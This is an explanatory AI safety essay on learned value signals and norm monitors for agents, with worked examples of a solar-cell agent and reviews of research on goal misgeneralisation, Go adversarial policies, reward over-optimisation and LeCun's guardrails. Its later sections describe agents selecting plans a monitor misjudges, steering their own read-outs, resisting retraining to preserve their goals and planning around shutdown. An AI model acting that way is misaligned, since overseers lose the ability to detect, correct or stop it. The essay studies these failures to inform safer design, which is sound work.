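Here s is the state before a step, a is the action and s′ is the state afterwards. Φ assigns a number to every state and is zero at the start and end of an episode, so any amount it adds at one step is offset at other steps.

For simplicity, let γ = 1, and let Φ be −1 while the rival's file is open and 0 otherwise. Suppose R counts one violation when the agent opens the file and none when it uses the data. Then R′ gives 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 for opening the file and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for using the data. Both add up to 1, so you can't tell from the totals which step broke the norm. But if a colleague hands the agent a project with the file already open, using the data counts as no violation under R and one under R′.

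An overseer who sees only value signals faces a different ambiguity. A complete set of signals would show which step broke the norm, but each signal averages over an action's possible outcomes. For example, downloading a file from a shared folder might yield published data half the time and a rival's unpublished data the other half. A sensible rule counts getting unpublished data as a violation, while a perverse rule counts getting published data as one. Both give the download an expected value of 0.5, so the readings in training are identical. If the folder at the real company contains only unpublished data, the sensible rule gives 1 and the perverse rule gives 0.

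Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. We can choose any expected rewards for all the actions whose consequences have different probabilities in the new environment than in training, and some reward function will produce them while still matching every value signal from training. The proof requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. It also applies only to the readings alone, because someone who could match each label to the file that received it would immediately spot the perverse rule.

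These theorems show which candidates the data fail to rule out, but they don't predict which one a neural network will learn, and it may be very unlikely to learn a perverse one. They also assume a finite environment that the agent observes fully, and data generated exactly as the learning method assumes, which human labellers rarely provide. Skalse and colleagues also find that the ambiguity in most kinds of data is harmless when the aim is to find the best policy for the same environment. This helps explain how a monitor could work well for years on familiar projects and then fail on a new one. Skalse and colleagues suggest that designers could reduce the ambiguity by collecting data in several different environments.

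### Small errors on average, large errors on one plan

No real read-out fits its labels perfectly, and even a small average error can include large errors on a rare type of plan. If the average error over all training plans is ε, and one type makes up a share p of them, then the average error on that type can be as large as ε/p, up to the maximum of 1. With ε = 0.01, the readings for a type that makes up 20% of the plans can be off by at most 0.05 on average. But if sabotage makes up 1% or less of the plans, its readings can be off by 1, so the read-out could give every act of sabotage in training a reading of 0.

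The company cares about the damage done when the agent acts on such an error. Researchers measure this damage as regret, the difference between the best result available and the result the agent gets. Lukas Fluri and colleagues study this problem for learned reward functions in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result about agents. It compares a true goal with a proxy goal that favours the same behaviour in most training situations but different behaviour elsewhere. Each goal is scored from 0 to 1. A situation is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still score more than C below the best possible score on the true goal. In all other situations, whatever is best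 for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Distinguishing situations make up a share α of training and a larger share β of the situations after release.

Suppose training produces an agent whose average score is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that meets this standard but pursues the proxy perfectly after release and loses more than βC. With α = ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, that loss is more than 0.72 out of a possible 1. A policy that always follows the proxy meets the standard because it loses nothing in 99% of training situations and at most 1 in the rest, for an average loss of at most 0.01. Like the identifiability results, the theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not whether training would find it.

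### Reporting the facts or predicting the reviewers

In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues described an especially difficult case of this ambiguity, called Eliciting Latent Knowledge. An AI may know things that its overseers don't, and the overseers would like to train some part of it to report what it knows. But they can reliably label only the questions they can answer themselves. As Byrnes summarizes it, a system that has learned to answer those questions correctly may answer the others correctly too, or it may give whatever answer the overseers will think is right.

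The solar-cell agent could have two read-outs, F and H. F measures whether the plan, as the agent understands it, contains a violation, and H predicts whether the reviewers will find one. The company trains on 10,000 plans that the reviewers investigated fully and labelled correctly, and both read-outs match every label. Then the agent proposes a plan in which a contractor shows the reviewers what the agent knows is a forged licence for the rival's data. F gives 0.97 and H gives 0.02.

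Perfect labels didn't help, because the company got them by leaving out every plan that would have fooled the reviewers. Putting those plans back would make things worse, because the reviewers would label them as clean, and mistaken labels favour H. Better-informed reviewers, who check every licence with the issuer, would catch this forgery, but H could then learn to predict what they would find.

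Training may still produce F if F is much easier to learn, because, according to *What Values May an AI Learn?*, a critic favours the simpler of two functions that predict reward about equally well. In the chatbot example, however, honesty had no such advantage. Byrnes accepts that training on questions with known answers might work, but describes the general problem as still unsolved.

### A critic that valued the wall

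Experiments with games show what some real critics have learned from ambiguous training. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded.

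These agents had critics, so the researchers could check the value signals directly. They averaged the critic's output over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. As in the example of the file-sharing service, two features had always appeared together, and the critic had learned to value the wrong one. Anyone using this critic to predict whether the agent was about to earn its reward would have got a high reading at the wall at the end of a level, even with no coin there.

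Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's value peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to get the coin. This type of training uses the critic to improve the actor, but the actor can still make moves that the critic rates poorly. In Byrnes's design, a thought survives only if it gets a high verdict, so the planner's choices should match the critic's values more closely, but that wouldn't correct a critic that valued the wrong thing.

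When two features fit the training data equally well, which one a network learns depends partly on which is easier to learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, with a reward that favoured neither the colour nor the shape. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape.

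An earlier inspection of a CoinRun critic was more reassuring. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on the original version of the game for about 2 billion steps and traced its value estimate to objects on the screen. Coins, enemies and obstacles seemed to affect the estimate in sensible ways. To check this interpretation, they edited the network's weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. The share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed.

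The inspection method evidently found features that mattered. But the coin was at the end of every level in this version too, so the results don't establish that a coin would raise the estimate anywhere else. One of the critic's mistakes adds to this doubt. Its estimate of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step when it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and the shape happened to be next to a wall. The two studies used different versions of the game, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, they suggest that inspecting a value function on familiar cases can leave the training ambiguity unresolved.

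### Certain of winning a lost game

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a system much more capable than the simple CoinRun agents would have better value signals. It studied KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Part of KataGo's network estimates the chance of winning from the current position and learns from the results of games the program plays against itself. The rules of Go determine the winner, so the label is always correct and any error in the estimate is a prediction error.

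Wang and colleagues found an opponent that could get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the opponent then captured. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before KataGo lost the ring. Across the games KataGo lost this way, its prediction error stayed above normal until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. In some games the estimate swung wildly before it settled on a loss. Amateurs can beat the same opponent, so the positions aren't hard by human standards.

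KataGo also looks ahead before it moves, and searching more made its evaluations of decisive positions more accurate. But even when it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, it lost 36 of 50 games. So letting an agent think longer before it reports a reading may reduce a monitor's error without removing it.

KataGo's developer then added ring positions to its training, starting 0.08% of its practice games from them at first and later a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that this stopped the original opponent, but a new variant of the same strategy still won 56% of games against the KataGo network of May 2024, even with 65,536 search steps per move. They also trained a version of KataGo for nine rounds against successive variants. It learned to beat the earlier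 opponents, but a newly trained one won 81% of games against it at 512 search steps per move.

People see little difference between these rings and find them all about equally easy to defend. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily, even after many examples in which that feature decides the game. Switching KataGo to a different type of network, a vision transformer, didn't remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the practice games are the cause, because a program that plays only against itself never faces an opponent that reasons differently. They measured wins and losses rather than the programs' value estimates, but a program that repeatedly loses to the same capture has presumably kept misjudging it.

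The Go results show that a superhuman system can be almost certain and wrong about positions that amateurs understand, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues searched for these positions deliberately, and as far as they knew, nobody had exploited the weakness since KataGo's release in 2019. A company that judged a norm read-out by its everyday record could likewise miss a serious error.

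### How far wider training helps

The obvious remedy is to train on examples that have one feature without the other. A labelled plan that used a rival's data without the file-sharing service would have pushed w₁ towards 1, and the laptop plan would then have received a high reading. This approach works in CoinRun, where agents ran past the coin far less often when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) reports that after training with the coin's position varied within the last 20% of each level, the agent could handle coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning on the changed levels without reward information and pursued the coin.

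In these cases, the researchers already knew which features to separate. The designers of a norm read-out may not, and the situations that would separate them may be rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the effect of this rarity in three maze games, including one in which a mouse seeks cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. They varied the share of levels that distinguished the goal (the cheese, in this game) from a proxy (the corner) between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. With ordinary training on random levels, agents pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10% in two games and 1% in the third.

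Their alternative adds an adversary that picks the levels where the agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is largest. If the mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is highest on levels with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels until the mouse learns to look for cheese. In theory, an agent that comes within ε of the best possible result under this kind of training is also within ε of the best after release, whatever mix of the available levels it meets.

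In the game with the cheese in the corner, every version of the method succeeded when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the total, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest version was robust in all three games at every share above zero that the researchers tried. But it used the exact highest possible score for each level, which designers seldom know. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests.

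This is the most encouraging recent evidence, but it assumes that designers can generate the distinguishing situations and that the reward is correct in them. Both conditions are hard to meet for norm violations. The solar-cell company would need a simulator that can produce a forged licence and a labelling process that detects the forgery. More variety alone can't distinguish F from H. Because the experiments measured agents' behaviour, they provide only indirect evidence about the accuracy of value signals.

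Broader concepts might reduce the number of examples a read-out needs. Hilton and colleagues found some support for this in CoinRun. Agents trained on only 100 levels completed 62% to 64% of new levels, and two researchers judged 4% to 53% of the agents' features to be interpretable. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99% of new levels, and 70% to 96% of their features were judged interpretable. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis that diverse training produces interpretable features highly unproven.

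According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, capable minds of all kinds will settle on roughly the same high-level concepts. If that is true, and a norm violation is as natural a concept as a tree, a few good labels might be enough to attach the read-out to it. *What Values May an AI Learn?* considers the hypothesis plausible for many concepts but doubts that it holds for kindness, helpfulness and honour, which may seem simple to people only because of how human minds work. It warns that a critic could learn a mix of patterns that happen to predict reward instead of these concepts.

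Language models have broad concepts from human text, and they mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way. In the January 2026 revision of *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that this success won't carry over to brain-like AGI. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating people, whereas the agents he has in mind learn their values from reward, starting from a random value function. *What Values May an AI Learn?* also attributes much of current models' good behaviour to the fact that they start by imitating people, and says it is unclear how long the effect will last as developers add more reinforcement learning.

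Some situations are also too dangerous to include in training or testing. *What Values May an AI Learn?* uses the term "distributional leap" for the shift from situations where an AI can't do catastrophic harm to ones where it could take over. Developers can't test what happens after that shift, because a failure there would leave nobody able to correct it. The solar-cell company can stage a hundred data thefts and label them all correctly, but it can't stage a real chance for the agent to escape human control. A simulated chance would help only if the read-out classified a plan for a real escape the same way as a plan for a simulated one.

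## What happens when a capable agent searches for plans that the monitor will pass?

KataGo lost because outsiders searched for positions that it misjudged. An agent that proposes many plans and keeps the ones that score well can run a similar search on its own monitor, even if it has no wish to mislead anyone. How strongly that search favours plans that the monitor misjudges depends on how the company uses the readings.

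Suppose the monitor has an independent 1% chance of missing each norm-breaking plan, meaning that it gives the plan a reading below the company's 5% threshold. The solar-cell agent has thought of 100 norm-breaking plans, and it prefers every one of them to its best permitted plan.

### A log, a veto and a reward

The company could keep the readings in a log that affects neither the agent's choices nor its training. The agent then carries out its favourite plan, which breaks a norm, and the log flags that plan 99 times out of 100. The log doesn't stop the plan, but it stays as accurate as in testing because the agent picks its plan without regard to the reading.

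A veto works differently. The agent goes down its list and carries out the first plan that passes. It reaches a permitted plan only if the monitor catches all 100 violating ones, which has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. So it carries out a violating plan with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If the monitor misses 1% of violating plans, an agent that tries 10 of them has about a 10% chance of getting at least one past it. With 500, the chance is over 99%. The monitor still catches 99% of the violating plans it reads, and its veto is better than nothing, because without it the agent would break a norm every time. But a company that measured a 1% miss rate and expected trouble in 1% of projects would badly underestimate the risk.

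The company could halt the agent after its first rejected plan, which brings the risk back down to 1%, or after its third, which allows about 3%. But this limit covers only the plans that the agent submits. In Byrnes's design the read-out sits inside the agent, and if it affects the verdict at all, the agent tends to drop each thought that gets a bad reading and try another. It may have dropped hundreds of candidates before it submits one.

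The third use is to make the readings part of the reward, so that the agent loses reward in training for plans that the monitor flags. Here the pressure builds from one project to the next. Suppose there are 100 kinds of violation, of which the monitor always catches 99 and misses one. The agent starts out choosing all 100 equally often. Each round of training halves how often it chooses the kinds that the monitor catches and doesn't change how often it chooses the missed kind. After seven rounds, the missed kind makes up 56% of the remaining violations, and after ten rounds, 91%. Total violations have fallen by about 99%, which is a benefit, but the monitor now catches only 9% of those that remain, down from 99% at the start.

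In practice, a monitor's log seldom stays clean. *The technical alignment problem* describes what Byrnes calls the usual agent debugging loop: developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, change something and try again. If they judge the result by the monitor's log, they are selecting for versions of the agent that produce clean logs. Suppose 10% of versions are well behaved and always produce a clean log, and each of the others has a 5% chance of producing one. Of the versions with clean logs, 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or 69%, are well behaved, which is much better than 10%. But the other 31% of the versions that developers release have faults that the log didn't show.

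Byrnes expects the loop to work for some time and then fail abruptly. An agent that is good enough at planning will treat a possible shutdown as an obstacle to plan around, much as a person packs a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed. A log that people act on is also an obstacle for such an agent, because people can use it to stop a plan, though later than a veto would.

### When the monitor's errors are related

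Real plans are rarely independent. For example, 20 of the 100 might use the same contractor. The table shows how the chance of a violation under a veto depends on how the errors are related.

| The monitor's errors | 10 violating plans preferred | 100 violating plans preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of plans missed, independently | 10% | 63% |
| 1% missed, and plans in the same family of ten share an error | 1% | 10% |
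| 1% missed, and all the plans share one error | 1% | 1% |
| 10% of these particular plans missed, independently | 65% | over 99.9% |

Shared errors lower the risk for a single project, because 100 variations on one idea give the agent only one real chance to get past the monitor. Over many projects, the same errors can make the outcome more extreme. If a company runs 1,000 projects like this one and the errors are independent, it should expect about 630 violations. If the only possible error is a permanent blind spot that has a 1% chance of existing, the expected number is 10, but the company has a 99% chance of no violations and a 1% chance of 1,000.

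The last row is the worrying one when the agent is capable. A company measures its monitor's miss rate on the plans it has, which are mostly ordinary. A capable agent may rank some plans highest because they are unusual, and the read-out is least reliable on unusual plans. A monitor with a 1% miss rate overall could easily have a 10% miss rate on these.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

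James Smith and Robert Winkler described a general version of the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on business decisions. Managers estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. Let μ be an option's true value and v its estimate, let i be the option with the highest estimate, and let j be the option that is really best. Then

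E[vᵢ] ≥ E[vⱼ] = μⱼ ≥ E[μᵢ]

The first step holds because i has the highest estimate, the second because the estimate for j is unbiased, and the third because no option is better than j. The disappointment grows with the number of options. If all the options are worth the same and the errors are normally distributed, the highest of 3 estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, the highest of 10 by 1.54, and the highest of 100 by 2.51.

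The same thing happens in reverse when an agent looks for a low norm reading. If every plan has a true 10% chance of violating a norm and the readings have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the lowest of 10 readings will be about 5.4% on average and the lowest of 100 about 2.5%. The plan chosen from 100 now passes the 5% threshold, but it is no safer than the others.

Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulling noisier estimates more strongly. In this example, the correct adjustment would move every reading back to 10%, and the company would halt the agent. This method requires a sound prior expectation, which is hard to form for a new kind of plan.

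A measure can fail under selection for reasons other than random noise. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it. Byrnes retells the story of a Soviet shoe factory that earned bonuses for the number of shoes it made from a fixed supply of leather, and so made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four types. Regressional Goodhart is the optimiser's curse. In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the normal range breaks down at the edge. For example, the solar-cell agent's plans might break fewer norms the less outside data they use, until the agent proposes using none and inventing the measurements. Causal Goodhart means changing the measure without changing what it was supposed to measure, as when the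 agent switches off the program that checks the network log. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other aims exploits the measure. For instance, a contractor who wants the company's business might learn which offers the monitor lets through and word his own to match.

A more precise read-out reduces the first type but may do nothing about the others. Filtering out all surprising plans would deal with more of them, but Byrnes points out that it would also remove plans people want, which meet a specification in a way they wouldn't have thought of. He sees no principled line between doing that and exploiting a loophole in the specification.

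How bad the outcome gets also depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models an option's score as its true value plus an independent error. If both follow the same normal distribution with mean zero, an option with a score of t has an expected true value of t/2, so selecting for higher scores keeps raising the expected true value. If the error instead has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but much less rare than under a normal distribution, a huge score almost always comes from a huge error. The expected true value of the top option then falls back to that of an option picked at random.

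Developers who train language models with a learned reward usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this doesn't help if the reward's errors have heavy tails. The model can then earn arbitrarily high reward with no gain in true value by producing outputs with enormous errors slightly more often, which barely changes its overall behaviour. Their measurements of existing reward models were consistent with light tails, so the theorem is more relevant to possible systems than to present ones. A norm reading can't have an enormous error, since it lies between 0 and 1. The result matters more for a total value with no upper limit, where a giant error in expected progress could outweigh any norm reading.

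### Measuring over-optimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton traced such a failure from start to finish in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied reward models, which are networks that learn from comparisons between answers and then score new ones. Collecting human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised a language model to score highly on a proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

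They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the language model's outputs have moved from where they started. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The gold score then followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and with reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Both curves rise and then fall while the proxy's own score keeps going up. The first peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and takes e times that distance, about 2.7 times, to lose all its gains.

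For best-of-n sampling, d² is about log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives d ≈ 1.2 for 10 samples, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.6 for a million, so the pressure grows quite slowly with the number of samples. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more, which is mildly reassuring about capability itself. The general shape of these results has held up better than the specific numbers, which came from language models that are now several generations old and a gold model that was only a stand-in for human judgement.

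Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Quality still declined when the models moved too far from their starting point, often before the first pass through the training data was complete.

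The closest study to the veto is about code generation. *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, 2024) examines language models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. The tests in common benchmarks are incomplete, so some wrong programs pass. If a wrong program does harm, the best number of attempts is finite, and in the study it was often below 10. Programs that passed were also more likely to be correct when a stronger model had written them.

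That last result gives some reason for optimism about capable agents. The 63% in the worked example assumes that the agent prefers 100 violating plans to anything permitted. If a more capable agent thinks of a better legitimate way to test the solar cell, perhaps only two violating plans will outrank it, and the risk drops to about 2%. Greater capability therefore makes a veto less safe if it mainly helps the agent find violating plans that it prefers to any permitted one, and safer if it mainly helps the agent find better permitted plans.

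### Learned vetoes in robotics

Robotics researchers have built vetoes of this kind using a safety critic, a model that predicts whether an action will lead to a failure, such as a fall. It learns by the same rule as the norm read-out, with a label of 1 if the robot has failed and 0 otherwise. The robot may take only actions whose predicted risk is below a threshold.

Krishnan Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a critic on one task and then used it to restrict the robot while it learned a related one. In simulations of navigation, walking on four legs and turning an object in a robotic hand, their method led to substantially fewer accidents than standard reinforcement learning, and learning was faster and more stable. In *Recovery RL* (2021), Brijen Thananjeyan and colleagues added a second policy that takes over when the critic predicts too much risk and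 steers the robot back to safety. Their method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on a physical robot.

These are good results for a learned veto, but they come from tasks where the label is almost beyond dispute, such as whether a robot has dropped a ball. The gains are also relative to other methods, so they don't show that the absolute failure rate is low. An improvement by a factor of 20 would be excellent for dropped balls but could still be inadequate for plans where one failure is too many.

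Safety critics are also subject to the optimiser's curse. Suppose a robot has five possible actions, each with a true risk of 10%. The critic's reading for each is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, so it is right on average. In 31 cases out of 32, at least one action will get a reading of 2%, and the robot will take it if the threshold is 5%. The learning rule then passes that optimistic 2% back to the previous step. Over ten steps like this, the critic's readings imply an 18% chance of failure, while the true chance is 65%.

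Experience corrects some of this. When the critic underestimates an action's risk, the robot takes the action, fails, and receives a label of 1. Overestimates last longer, because the robot avoids those actions and never finds out that they were safe. A robot can safely learn from a few hundred falls in simulation. Correcting the optimism of the solar-cell agent's read-out would take actual violations and reviewers who notice them.

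Homanga Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained the critic to overestimate risk. The robot draws candidate actions until one passes. If none passes within a set number of tries, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. They proved a bound on the probability of failure that holds with high probability throughout training. In their experiments, the robots failed significantly less often than with earlier methods and performed comparably on the task. The fallback also matters because a simple veto could leave a robot doing nothing halfway through a step, which can be dangerous.

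### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build the veto into the way an agent plans. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, describes a system that starts with an estimate of the state of the world. A world-model predicts the states that a sequence of actions would lead to. A task objective measures how far the last of these is from the goal, and guardrail objectives add a cost for unsafe states along the way. The system searches for the actions that minimise the total. A simple version is

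minimise T(s_n) + λ[G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_n)]

where each s is a predicted state, T is the task cost, G is the guardrail cost and λ sets its weight.

LeCun argues that such a system would be safe by design, whereas fine-tuning is an attempt to correct a system's behavior after it has been built. The guardrail terms are immutable, so later training cannot weaken them. They apply to the whole predicted course of events and to every level of a hierarchical plan. In his example, a trip from his New York office to Paris breaks down into getting to the airport, taking a taxi, and walking down to the street, and the guardrails would apply to each of these steps. Because the world is uncertain, the system can also plan for the worst case that is plausible under its world-model. The proposal has changed little since. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) presents the same planner as the basis of the systems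 his company, AMI Labs, is developing.

LeCun also advises researchers to use reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome, and then only to adjust the world-model or the critic. An agent trained this way would have fewer occasions to learn habits that get past the guardrails. Each search could still put intense pressure on the guardrails. He prefers differentiable world-models, which let the planner follow the slope of the total cost downhill. Such a planner uses the guardrail's formula to find actions with a low guardrail cost, whereas the agent in the worked example only tried one plan after another.

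Under this formula, a guardrail cost is also weaker than a true veto unless λ is very large. Suppose using the rival's data has a task cost of 0.10 and a guardrail cost of 0.30, while repeating the company's own tests has a task cost of 0.70 and no guardrail cost. With λ = 1, the agent uses the rival's data, because the total of 0.40 is less than 0.70. With λ = 3, that plan costs 1.00, so the agent repeats the tests. LeCun seems to want something stricter. Crest Africa reported his proposal to hardwire AI so that it can only take actions that serve objectives people give it, subject to guardrails. But even a strict guardrail is applied to predicted states, so the download will pass if the world-model wrongly predicts that the rival has published its data.

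Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a hard-wired intrinsic cost that computes immediate discomfort, including damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded constraints, and a trainable critic that predicts future values of that cost. Only the intrinsic cost is immutable. The critic is a learned value function and can fail in all the ways that the norm read-out can.

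Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the immutable part has the same problem. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests that the intrinsic cost could make an agent feel good when people nearby are joyful and bad when they are in pain. Nobody can write code that recognises joy, so Byrnes guesses how a developer would do it. Human raters would score video frames from the robot's camera on questions such as whether a person is praising it, and a network would learn to predict the scores. The developer would then freeze the network and install it in the cost module.

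The frozen network then has to judge scenes unlike any that the raters saw, and the critic has to judge plans unlike any that the agent has tried. In both cases the agent's own search steers towards the mistakes. As a toy example, Byrnes imagines a robot that enjoys films of happy people, because they set off the frozen network, and starts making its own. While adjusting its editing program, it discovers a strange texture that scores much higher than any real scene. From the outside this is an error in the network, but the agent would simply experience a wonderful film. An error in the critic would likewise look to the agent like a clever solution to all its problems. Making the network immutable prevents drift but also preserves the error.

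LeCun's proposal is more convincing for some guardrails than for others. Limiting the force in a robot's arm requires only a sensor and a numerical threshold. A planner can't fool that comparison with an adversarial input, although it may still exploit errors in the predicted force. "Don't violate human norms" requires a learned judge, which will have errors that a planner can find. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a response to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might solve the problems Byrnes raised. LeCun's slides from 2024 and 2026 present guardrails as a component but don't explain how to write one for a concept such as harm or consent.

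### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes now believes, in what he admits is a bold claim, that the only hope of avoiding severely misaligned AGI is to use rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts as well as its behaviour. In the version he describes in *The technical alignment problem*, an interpretability system examines the planner and directly affects the reward. The Thought Assessors already form such a system, and he thinks human social instincts work in a similar way. But not every reward that depends on thoughts is an improvement. Curiosity rewards depend on what an agent finds new, and Byrnes expects them to make safety harder.

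Such a reward is the third use of a monitor and applies the strongest selection pressure. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to it in item 27 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), writing that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argues that optimising against a detector of misaligned thoughts selects partly for better-aligned thoughts and partly for misaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

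Byrnes cites this item and agrees that many plans for rewarding thoughts will fail, so the two disagree about whether any version can work. Much depends on which parts of the agent the penalty changes. In a network that developers train as a whole, penalizing a thought can reshape the concepts that make it up. In Byrnes's design, the world-model learns by predicting what will happen, and it needs the concept of a rival's unpublished data to predict that the rival will sue, so the penalty can't easily remove that concept. This separation weakens Yudkowsky's objection but doesn't answer it, because the monitor's verdict still decides which thoughts survive, and a thought that leads to the same download under a more innocent description has an advantage.

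Even if he is right about the pressure, thought-based rewards could be worth using. In the example with 100 kinds of violation, they eliminated about 99% of the violations but left the monitor nearly blind to the rest. Most developers would accept that trade for dropped balls or careless citations. It is a bad trade if the remaining 1% includes plans nobody could recover from, because the company would also have lost its means of noticing them.

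Byrnes doesn't claim to have found a version that works. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he describes two broad plans. One is to put desirable goals directly into the agent, and the other is to build a reward function modelled on human social instincts. He thinks both have severe problems that may be unsolvable. His biggest worry about the second is that social instincts may produce good conduct only in beings that think at human speed and live in a human society with some balance of power. He planned to spend 2026 working out what an AGI with such instincts would do.

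### The agent's influence on its own value signals

Besides searching for plans that already get good readings, the agent might change the readings themselves. Byrnes thinks that a planner in a brain-like agent wouldn't have direct control over its assessors, because the two parts learn from different signals and often work against each other. He recalls crying when a boss yelled at him because his brain judged that it was an appropriate time to cry, even though he very much didn't want to.

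An agent could gain some indirect control over its norm read-out, much as people can bring on tears by picturing kittens shivering in the rain. With some skill and patience, people may even be able to talk themselves into liking something they hate. The agent's planner can't choose the label, but it influences which concepts are active when the label arrives, and only those concepts get the blame. An agent can blame the wrong concept by accident, and Byrnes warns that an agent that reflects on itself may come to do it on purpose. An AGI might also be able to edit its own assessors, which no human can do.

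Whether a capable agent would want to search for plans that the monitor will pass depends on what it thinks of its own motives. Byrnes considers an agent that is supposed to obey the law, and distinguishes whether it values obeying the law from whether it values being an agent that does. If it values obeying the law but doesn't value having that motive, it has a reason to get rid of its respect for the law, like a person who wants to be free of a habit. If it doesn't value obeying the law but wants to be an agent that does, it has a reason to acquire that respect, and its designers should want it to succeed.

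He expects the answers to match in most cases. Wanting to obey the law leads to obeying it, so an agent that wants to obey the law will tend to approve of having that desire. People often wish they didn't have certain desires, but he suspects that this nearly always involves pride or shame about how others see them.

The same reasoning is a problem when the agent's motive is bad. An agent that wants a better solar cell above all else can foresee that new training might make it care less about solar cells, so it has a reason to prevent the training. Preserving its current goals helps an agent achieve almost any goal. A notable exception is a corrigible goal, which means the agent wants people to remain able to correct it and switch it off. Yet designers have to keep changing the value function to give the agent any sensible goals.

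Byrnes calls the result a terrifying handoff between two reasons the agent might be safe. Early in training, the agent may have bad motives but is too incompetent to interfere with its own learning. Later it can interfere, and its designers have to hope that by then it endorses the process that changes its goals. He thinks designers can't realistically make interference impossible for a highly capable and motivated agent.

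A norm read-out with a weight of zero gives the agent less reason to interfere, because the reading doesn't block any plan. That protection disappears once the agent understands that people read the log and retrain agents whose readings they dislike. If the agent understands this before it accepts correction, it gains a motive to influence the read-out while the company is using the log to decide whether its training has worked.

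## Do language models contain value signals that can be read?

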